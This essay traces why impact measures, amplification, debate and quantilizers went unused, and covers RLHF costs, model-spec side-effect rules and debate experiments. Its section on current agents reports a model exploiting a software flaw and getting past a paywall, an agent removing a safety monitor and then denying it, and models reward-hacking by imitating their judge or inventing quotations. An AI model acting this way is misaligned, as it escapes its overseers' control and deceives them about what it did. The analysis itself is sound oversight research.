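Turner looked back on this work in October 2024. He had expected a longer path to advanced AI, through robots and reinforcement learning in simulated games. Instead, AI systems learned language and, with it, many of the concepts people use. The old examples now seemed "quaint" to him. He found it hard to imagine that a robot run by a language model would know its owner wanted a clean room, yet take the request too literally and break vases to finish sooner. He could imagine it breaking them by accident, because it failed to predict what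 its movements would do.

He did not entirely give up on the idea. He wanted AI agents to check with him before taking actions with large effects, and thought AUP might one day help train that habit. But he added that simply asking the agent to check might be enough.

In a reply to one of Turner's earlier retrospectives, another researcher agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", meaning that their main benefit was to clarify concepts, and had also moved on from the topic. The reply appears to be Krakovna's, because its writer had worked on impact measures and mentions recommending Turner's research to colleagues at DeepMind, where Krakovna worked. It probably dates from late 2021 or later, because it refers to a paper on power-seeking that Turner presented at a conference then.

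In the same exchange, Turner asked whether anyone would ever plausibly say that alignment would have gone unsolved without his work on power-seeking, which had grown out of the work on impact. He thought no one would. His correspondent disagreed, and thought others might use Turner's theory to build safer systems. Neither said that a particular objection had defeated impact measures.

This gives some support to the view that the success of language models ended work on impact measures, but the dates don't fit well. Turner stopped working on impact measures several months before the release of ChatGPT, and he had begun to study power-seeking in 2019. He made his remarks about language models more than two years after he stopped, so they are better evidence about why he did not return than about why he left. The reply attributed to Krakovna does not mention language models, and in 2021 Krakovna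 had said that every known baseline had some drawback. Unsolved technical problems and doubts about usefulness probably did much to end the research, and the success of language models then removed a reason to resume it.

Turner's argument is also narrower than it first appears, because understanding an objection is different from acting on it. Language models make it much less likely that a system will fail to understand that people dislike broken vases. But developers still use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A reward for passing a test can omit as much as a reward for moving a box, so a model may know what its user would object to and still have learned to do whatever passes the test.

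The formal approach has not disappeared altogether, since Overman and Bayati carried AUP's penalty over to language-model agents in May 2026.

### Written rules about side effects

Developers now pursue much of the original aim through written instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) told the models to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action in proportion to the task. Its examples of side effects included buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and gaining access to more data. The rule was at the "root" level, which neither users nor outside developers can override.

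The same document addresses several of the problems with impact measures by having the model consult people. Before a long task, the model and the user agree on a scope that sets out what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The scope can list the permitted tools and a maximum cost, and it must include a time limit. If the user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead so that the user can recover them. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or trying a dry run.

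These instructions need no baseline or penalty weight, but they rely on the knowledge of ordinary human wishes that impact measures were meant to do without. Some of the old difficulties remain. OpenAI required any sub-agent to work within the same scope as the model that created it, which is a practical answer to a simple version of Armstrong's problem. It also gave a hypothetical example of a misunderstood task, in which a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes every file. That is close to the literal-minded robot Turner found hard to imagine.

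The document does not trace these rules to research on impact measures. OpenAI compares its scopes to the principle of least privilege in software security, under which a program gets only the access it needs. The earlier research did include the idea of asking before a drastic step. Lindner and colleagues, for example, suggested that a high impact score should prompt the system to consult its designer. But the idea is obvious enough that OpenAI could have arrived at it independently.

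On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a revised Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take "more consequential actions" and must use judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. He regretted the change, although he consulted an AI model whose assessment was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

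The revision made some protections more explicit. Models must not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. A rule that remains at the root level also requires them to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what appears to be a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A fixed penalty on spending would treat the two payments alike if the amounts were the same.

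Anthropic relies on a different kind of document, a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduced the current approach in January, describes the document as an account of the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, with the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, it influences the model more than a policy written only for human readers would.

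Both companies acknowledge that training falls short of these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about its models. The rules are therefore evidence of what developers want, but only weak evidence of what their agents do.

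### Labels on tools

Software engineers have also begun to label the tools that agents use. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. Another label, "idempotent", means that using the tool twice has the same result as using it once. Moving a meeting to Tuesday is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

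Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, stress that these labels are only advisory. They cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that the labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a tool would do. In their test environment, every tool is labelled pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive. They class sending an email as destructive, although it deletes nothing, because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. An agent has to propose any destructive action and wait for the user's approval.

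This is a much cruder measure of impact than AUP, but it avoids several of AUP's problems. The label is attached to an action, so the agent does not have to observe the whole world or predict the weather, and the person who writes the label makes the value judgment. However, deleting a duplicate file gets the same label as deleting the only copy of someone's thesis.

Agents do not reliably act on such information either. Before further training, a small language model in Kovalenko and Redchych's main test deleted or sent something without approval 94 times. Training on their examples taught models to ask first, but a model that never saw the labels learned to associate asking with particular tool names. It asked much less often when given new tools in an online shop, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only slightly. These were small models, and larger ones may generalize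 better.

### What agents still do

Larger models also make such mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents worked with imitation email, calendar and document services. The agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 percent of runs, even with full supporting software. In another 2026 study they cite, agents sometimes did not yet know whether a change had gone through, or had received the same request twice. Leading agents repeated the change in 56 to 74 percent of those cases, which in practice might mean paying an invoice twice.

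Those rates come from tests built to expose mistakes, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The repeated changes fit Turner's account fairly well. An agent that pays twice has probably lost track of what happened, much like a robot that misjudges where its arm will go. A label or a technical safeguard can help with such mistakes. In the same study, one measured rate of repetition fell from 28 to 4 percent when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system ignore duplicates.

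Other incidents are harder to explain as accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but did not report how often such cases occurred. Constantin reports another case, in which OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

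An impact penalty would probably have caught only some of these. It might have caught removing a monitor, which resembles disabling an off switch, one of Turner's test cases in 2019, and submitting a form, which may be impossible to withdraw. But reading data without paying for it changes very little in the world and might hardly affect what the agent could do later. It is wrong because the agent did not have permission, which neither relative reachability nor AUP measures.

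## Were the schemes too costly to compete?

Developers chose training on human ratings partly because it was cheap and improved their products immediately. Cost explains less about why they did not adopt amplification and impact measures, since the overheads that researchers measured were moderate and the larger figures were mostly guesses. Still, even a moderate cost was hard to justify because the schemes offered little that a developer could sell at the time.

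### What the schemes would have cost

Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question on the 2018 puzzles. The expert in those experiments was a program, but a company would have to pay a person. Hubinger notes that the combined system does not always need an actual human in it, so the amount the company paid would depend on how soon a model could take over the person's work. Christiano and colleagues did not estimate how many examples of that work the model would need to take over.

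The experiment also didn't show how much work it would take to write a complete set of subquestions for a task such as judging transit designs, because its puzzles came with one.

AUP's main overhead is learning the values of the auxiliary goals, which took 22 percent of the agent's training steps in SafeLife and two-thirds of its episodes in the gridworlds. Choosing the penalty weight can add more training, because a designer may have to train a new agent for each weight they try, which is easy in a gridworld but expensive for a large commercial system.

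| Scheme | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Computation | Measured on puzzles: about double per question |
| Amplification | Expert labour | Measured on puzzles with a program as the expert; no estimate for real tasks |
| Amplification | A broad set of subquestions | Asserted |
| AUP | Learning the auxiliary values | Reported for toy worlds: 22% of training steps in SafeLife |
| AUP | Tuning the penalty weight | Eight weights tried in toy worlds; slow tuning of powerful systems only asserted |
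| AUP | Implementation time | Asserted |

Turner named several of these overheads himself in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), a five-minute list of concerns that he either shared or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. He expected competition to push developers to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add overhead in computation, implementation time or training time. Training would take longer because designers would start with a very cautious agent and loosen the penalty slowly. He did not estimate the size of any of these overheads.

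Another item on the list would remain a problem even if the penalty added little overhead. If developers know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and rely on impact penalties until they learn how, the first developer to set the penalty too low or discard it "ends the game". If ten developers each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of doing so, the chance that all ten would keep the penalty for five years is only about 36 percent. Even a small overhead could therefore matter a great deal, because safety would depend on the developer least willing to accept it.

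A participant in the discussion that followed hoped for a method that would improve capability and alignment together, so that anyone who dropped it would clearly get a worse system. RLHF turned out to have this property, at least for the tasks customers were paying for.

### Why training on human ratings spread

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. The training data included roughly 13,000 prompts for the sample answers and 33,000 for the rankings. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, to save money.

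The training also took little computing power. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. Training the largest model on the sample answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training the reinforcement learning version took 60. Together, that is less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI got a much better product in return. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a developer could please its customers more by adding human feedback than by making the model a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, spending more on alignment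 was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

These figures may overstate how well the method worked, because the contractors who judged the results had also supplied the training data. However, other contractors who had supplied none of that data had similar preferences. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3.

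The method did have what Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by making the model better behaved. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the new training, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some tests. Ouyang and colleagues warn that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

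If amplification had required ten times as much compute for the reinforcement learning stage, that stage would have taken roughly 600 petaflop/s-days by the same figures, or about a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is far above the slight increase that Christiano's standard allows. But a company that had already paid for GPT-3 could have justified the expense if the result had been clearly better.

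Amplification probably would not have been worth its cost for most of OpenAI's customers, because it was meant for work that people cannot judge, and these customers seldom asked for such work. More than half of their prompts asked the model to write something or suggest ideas, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. A contractor can read such a story and say whether it is any good.

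RLHF was only partly a rival to the more ambitious schemes. The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano and Leike co-authored, calls it an important building block for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. The two could reasonably see RLHF as the first stage of their own plans, and it made money without the later stages.

### Ought turns decomposition into a product

Ought spent its early years paying people to split up questions. Once language models could do some of the steps, it built Elicit, a research assistant that divides a literature review into smaller tasks. The system suggests subquestions, finds relevant papers, answers each question from a paper's abstract and combines the answers into a summary. Ought's founders described this as a continuation of the earlier experiments, with models in place of people.

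The founders thought decomposition might be a safer way to train powerful AI, provided it could scale as well as end-to-end training, in which a developer rewards the model for the final result without specifying how to reach it. Christiano had set the same competitiveness condition. The founders meant to test it by pushing decomposition as far as current models allowed and trying to keep up with end-to-end systems.

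In its plans for 2022, Ought gave a commercial and a safety argument for supervising the steps. The commercial argument was that nobody can wait for the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision and use it as training data, so people have to judge the reasoning instead. The safety argument was that a system trained on outcomes may learn to game whatever measures them. Ought did not know which approach the most powerful systems would use, but it thought developers would find either one hard to abandon once it was established, especially outcome-based training. It therefore wanted to establish supervision of the steps early.

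About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit by then, which shows that a decomposed system can be useful. Showing that decomposition can compete would require a comparison with an end-to-end system built at similar cost. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards outcomes. Ought's worry that outcome-based training would become entrenched was reasonable, but the spread of such training doesn't prove that decomposition was worse.

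Elicit also did not implement iterated amplification. It ran a planned sequence of model calls for users, without the repeated distillation that was supposed to make the model steadily more capable. Ought kept only the idea of dividing work into steps that people can inspect.

Ought's plan to turn its research into a product, Elicit, drew a new objection from a reader, who worried that the tool would help careless companies and armies and speed up AI research in general. Ought answered that it favoured more altruistic users and would monitor how people used Elicit. It accepted that Elicit might contribute something to AI capabilities, but expected the benefit to safety research to outweigh this. It also said that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to succeed commercially.

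### Ngo's account of the laboratories

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks incentives at the laboratories shaped safety research more than the merits of the schemes did. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that OpenAI's researchers separated the theory from their engineering almost immediately. Christiano, Irving and Leike had each proposed a way to supervise systems that people cannot judge, but the practical work that followed was on RLHF. Ngo sees little difference between that work and what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done. He knows of only two attempts at such supervision within OpenAI that were more principled, and neither made much progress.

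By his account, safety arguments also helped to justify larger models. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy internally, while Irving supported it. Irving recalled that the researchers struggled to get models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

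Irving then moved to DeepMind, whose leaders had paid relatively little attention to language models. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to fail because it was too easy, but came to think a real chatbot needed it.

Researchers at Anthropic replaced some human ratings with ratings by AI systems, then used models to write tests and look for faults. Ngo objects that the company handed more and more of the checking to models instead of developing principled ways for people to verify what models do. RLHF was supposed to be a step towards the "next thing" in supervision, but "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

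Ngo blames money, prestige and a reluctance to criticize powerful colleagues, and says he shared these failings. He calls the result "pragmatic alignment", a culture that accepted almost any argument for building AI as long as it included a mention of safety. His account of who built what is more reliable than his account of their motives, because he says openly that he does not treat people's stated reasons as authoritative.

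The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the field that includes debate and amplification. Marks thought it was right to study RLHF first. If researchers had started with debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the debating had helped or whether the human labels alone would have been enough. He accepted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was almost unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He wanted a more careful comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

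Ngo answered that researchers learn little by asking only whether a method works, and that he wanted research driven by curiosity about how models behave. The disagreement is partly about what good science looks like, so the history of RLHF cannot settle it.

Other replies bear more directly on cost. One commenter pointed out that a company has to align its current model well enough to sell it, so it will pay for that work whether or not anyone there cares about long-term safety. Another distinguished problems that companies can easily see, which they have every reason to solve, from problems that are harder to recognize. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported that about half of those it tested correlated strongly with general capability, including benchmarks of how well a model matches human preferences. A developer can make progress on such a benchmark simply by building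 a more capable model.

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributed to the success of chatbots. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good sample dialogues. Ngo disagrees, citing the contractors' preference for the small InstructGPT model over one a hundred times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the larger model as GPT-3 without their human data, so that comparison combines the effects of the sample answers and reinforcement learning. Their other results do show that reinforcement learning improved on the sample answers alone. Barnes thought the hundredfold figure was probably exaggerated, because the smaller model had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it.

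A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had approved of OpenAI's second paper on using human feedback to summarize text. Yudkowsky explained that he was happy that the researchers had realized the method breaks down when optimized too far, and had measured how much optimization it could withstand. Ngo said this approval moved him slightly towards seeing the pragmatic work as a reasonable bet at the time.

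### Quantilizers and the penalty in RLHF

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to limit optimization. A quantilizer picks from the top-scoring fraction *q* of actions, choosing each in proportion to how often a trusted source would choose it. Quantilizers are a useful test of the cost explanation because they need neither a tree of helpers nor a set of auxiliary value functions.

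This gives a simple guarantee. If the source takes an action with probability *p*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*/*q*. For any kind of harm, including kinds that the designer never thought of,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the source.

With *q* at 0.01, expected harm can be at most 100 times the ordinary level. For example, an operator who chooses evenly at random among 10,000 actions, one of them disastrous, takes the disastrous one about once in 10,000 decisions. If a faulty reward ranks that action among the top 100, the quantilizer takes it about once in 100 decisions. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action would take it every time if it ranked first.

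The guarantee depends on how rarely the source causes disasters. If an operator causes a disaster once in 50 decisions, a hundredfold limit allows disaster every time. The limit also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Over two steps, a sequence can become 10,000 (100 × 100) times as likely as it was under the source. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but ordinary operators may supply few good plans for an unfamiliar task.

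Quantilizers are easy to build but take extra computation to run. To choose from the best 1 percent, a system has to generate roughly 100 or more candidates for every decision. It also gives up some performance, since it chooses at random from the top candidates instead of taking the best one. Taking the best of 100 samples would keep the same limit, under which no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source, because an action can win only if it appears among the samples. This simpler technique is well known, but the samples usually come from a language model whose ordinary behaviour nobody has shown to be safe.

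RLHF includes a softer limit, which developers use widely. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT received

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the model in training with how likely it was under the model that had learned only from sample answers. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty for giving it is about 4.6β. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

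On average, the penalty equals β times a quantity called the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has strayed from the original. But a small average can hide a very large change in one answer. Suppose a harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance under the original model, and training raises it to 10 percent while reducing all the other answers in proportion. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.06.

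A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.61, and can make the harmful answer at most 100 times as likely. The trained model has less than a quarter of that divergence, yet it makes the harmful answer 100,000 times as likely.

A fairly small error in the reward model could produce this result. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1 and every other answer scoring the same, the harmful answer reaches 10 percent if the reward model rates it about 1.2 points too high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about three-quarters of raters would prefer an answer that leads another by that much. A larger β makes this result less likely, but for any fixed β, a large enough error in the reward model would still produce it.

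Developers also have a reason to keep β low. When OpenAI raised it to try to recover abilities that InstructGPT had lost, the model's reward fell significantly, and two of the test scores never fully recovered. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning worked better.

The comparison is evidence that developers did not just choose the least demanding method. The penalty in RLHF requires a second model to score every answer, which takes extra compute. Developers accepted this because models that exploit the reward model give visibly bad answers. A quantilizer protects against rare disasters, so a developer would notice its lower scores every day and might never see the disaster it prevented.

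### Could laboratories afford the schemes now?

Large AI companies could now pay for most of the overheads that researchers measured. Ngo cites an estimate that capital spending by five technology companies exceeds the world's investment in oil and natural gas production. Writing a large set of subquestions or hiring experts to answer them would cost little by comparison.

Some costs grow with the training budget, however. A scheme that adds 20 percent to the cost of training still adds 20 percent when the budget grows a hundredfold, and a rival can spend that money on a more capable model. Labour may become a smaller share of the cost, since the same records can train larger models, but extra computation for every training example does not. Cost is therefore part of the explanation even for very rich companies, and it matters most when competitors are close.

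Staffing suggests that laboratories gave this work a low priority when the schemes were new. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of roughly 400 people. The essay adds that OpenAI wanted to hire more but could find few good researchers working on the problem. That shortage made the schemes harder to implement, and faster computers would not have removed it. The figure is too old to show much about laboratories today.

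The record partly supports the view that amplification was too costly to compete. Developers adopted cheaper related methods, first human ratings, which amplification's own supporters helped to develop, and then ratings by AI systems. But these methods did not solve the problem that amplification was meant to solve. The cost explanation is weaker for impact measures, because their reported overhead was moderate and their technical faults would have remained even if computation had been free.

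Cost alone cannot explain why the schemes went unused. Developers paid for RLHF because it improved their next product. Amplification could have done the same only with models good enough to break a difficult question into parts and judge them, and no such models existed in 2018.

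## Did the schemes need models that did not yet exist?

Amplification and debate both need models that can read, ask questions and argue, and no such models existed when researchers proposed the schemes in 2018. That explains why the first experiments were so small. The lack of capable models explains much less about why the schemes went unimplemented after 2021, when a language model could already carry out amplification's basic step on real text, or after about 2023, when models could argue about a long story. Researchers then returned to debate and eventually trained a large model with it. They returned to only parts of amplification, and the current practices that most resemble it mostly leave out the trusted person it relies on.

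### The missing parts in 2018

Amplification needs one language model to answer subquestions and another to predict what a person would ask. Christiano and colleagues avoided needing either by using puzzles and a hand-written program.

Irving and colleagues put off debates in language for a similar reason, and their experiment with handwritten digits did not train any debaters either. Each debater was a search program that used the judge to score 10,000 continuations before revealing a pixel. The experiment showed what skilful play could achieve in a tiny game, but not whether training would produce skilful players. The result also depended on requiring the dishonest debater to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell from 88.9 to 74.4 percent.

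Irving and colleagues used people to try debate in words. They built a website where two players argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If the honest player points out a cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal games, but they left formal tests for later.

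Debate needed a better model than amplification did, because a debater has to find the flaw in a strong opponent's case. Amplification only requires that a person with several helpers does a little better than one helper alone, so it could in principle have started with quite a weak language model.

### Summarizing whole books

In 2021, OpenAI tried something close to amplification when it trained GPT-3 to summarize novels for raters who had not read them (Wu, Ouyang et al., *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Christiano and Leike managed the team.

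A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage. The program then joined the summaries and cut the result into new passages for the model to summarize, repeating this until one summary was left. Each level was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a 200,000-word novel shrinks to 20,000 words, then 2,000, then 200. The model was also given its earlier summaries from the same level so it could follow the story.

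Training at each level was ordinary RLHF. People rating an upper-level summary read only the shorter summaries it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data by having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. The model's work on small pieces thus let people supervise a task too long to check directly, which is the central idea of amplification.

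They tested the method on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 percent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average they were much better.

Mistakes in lower-level summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in any chapter's summary. Ought had the same difficulty earlier, when its judges saw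 only short quotations from film reviews.

Training at the upper levels helped less than the researchers had hoped. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the summaries that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model they trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before. They suspected this was partly because each round of training changes the summaries that the next level receives, so the model keeps receiving text unlike the text it was trained on. Amplification had worked despite similar changes on the 2018 puzzles, but novels seem to have been harder.

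Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of amplification with two changes: a fixed program splits up the book, and training starts with the smallest pieces. They also skipped distillation, which would have meant training one model to go straight from a book to its summary. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, far less than a book, so the lack of a suitable model did block this part of the scheme. Later models can read a whole book at once, which removes the obstacle. The book also no longer has to be split up for the model, although a rater who has not read it still needs help.

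### Debates in words

The first tests of debate on written questions used people both to argue and to judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for the correct answer to a question about a long text and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate. Real debates involve replies, so the same group, which included Samuel Bowman of New York University, added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The group hired professional writers to rebut each argument and paid them a bonus when the judge chose their side.

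Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals answered 72.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 74.8 percent for judges who saw only the passage and some quotations from it. The difference was not statistically significant. Better language models would not obviously have changed this result, because people wrote the arguments, and a sample of those arguments was rated good in quality. A more likely reason for the result is that the judges could look through the passage themselves for up to five minutes, so they needed the debaters less.

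Bowman (2023) explained in a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that his group had continued to use human debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting". Nine months earlier, the best models could only just begin to answer questions about stories of this length. The group hired many of the university's competitive debaters for several hours a week over several months. This time the judges could read only the excerpts that the debaters quoted. They reached about 84 percent accuracy, roughly 10 points higher than judges who questioned a single adviser assigned an answer to defend. Even after that practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 percent of questions.

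Language models took over the debating soon afterwards. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds over questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not read the stories, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| Study | Who argued | What the judge could read | Correct with debate | Correct with one adviser | Correct with neither |
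|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | The passage, for up to five minutes | 72.2% | Not tested | 74.8% |
| Bowman | Student debaters | Quotations | About 84% | About 10 points lower | Not reported in the talk |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 76% | 54% | 48% |

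Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018, at least on questions that quotations can settle.

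The gains over unaided judges are large partly because those judges knew almost nothing about the story. A model judge that could read the whole text was right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent with debate. The experiment shows that debaters can pass on evidence the judge cannot see, but amplification and debate were also meant for cases where the judge has all the evidence yet cannot follow the reasoning.

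Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used weaker models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. Debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other questions, it gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

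Kenton and colleagues warn that a single adviser is a weak baseline for debate, because the experimenters told it to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also let the adviser choose its own answer, which is closer to normal use, and found that judges were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed the choice, judges were better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges did poorly partly because they had been trained to answer questions rather than weigh arguments.

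More capable models have improved these results, though unevenly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution. A critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study used five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair both proposing and criticizing. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that counts correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

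The three successful pairs were the most capable ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. This is good evidence for the explanation that the schemes were premature, although Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

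They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and further replies made no measurable difference, which is less encouraging for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it. The theoretical case for debate relies on long exchanges, because each additional reply lets the judge settle a harder question. If one criticism is enough, a developer can use a reviewer model instead of a debate.

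### Training models by debate

The results so far, except some early work that Bowman described, concern models that had not learned to debate. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. By late 2023, researchers at Anthropic were training Claude 2 to win short debates before a judge that was also a version of Claude 2. Bowman reported that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but that its scores were "still not great".

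Later trials gave mixed results. *When Debate Fails* tried the prover-estimator version of debate on small models with little success. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another trial from the same year in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

The largest success came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. The model being trained solved each problem as Alice and criticized the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice's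 reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

For comparison, they trained the same model without Bob, and again with the correct answers as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. Accuracy differed by only two points, but the two models behaved quite differently as training went on. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of Alice's solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic, and Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters most where nobody has the correct answers,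 because a developer there cannot tell when to stop training.

Debate needed a word limit to produce these results. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which solved the problem but also prevented Bob from explaining a subtle mistake in full. They think debaters trained without such restrictions will exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, so further rounds can be useful in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them when the debaters were not trained.

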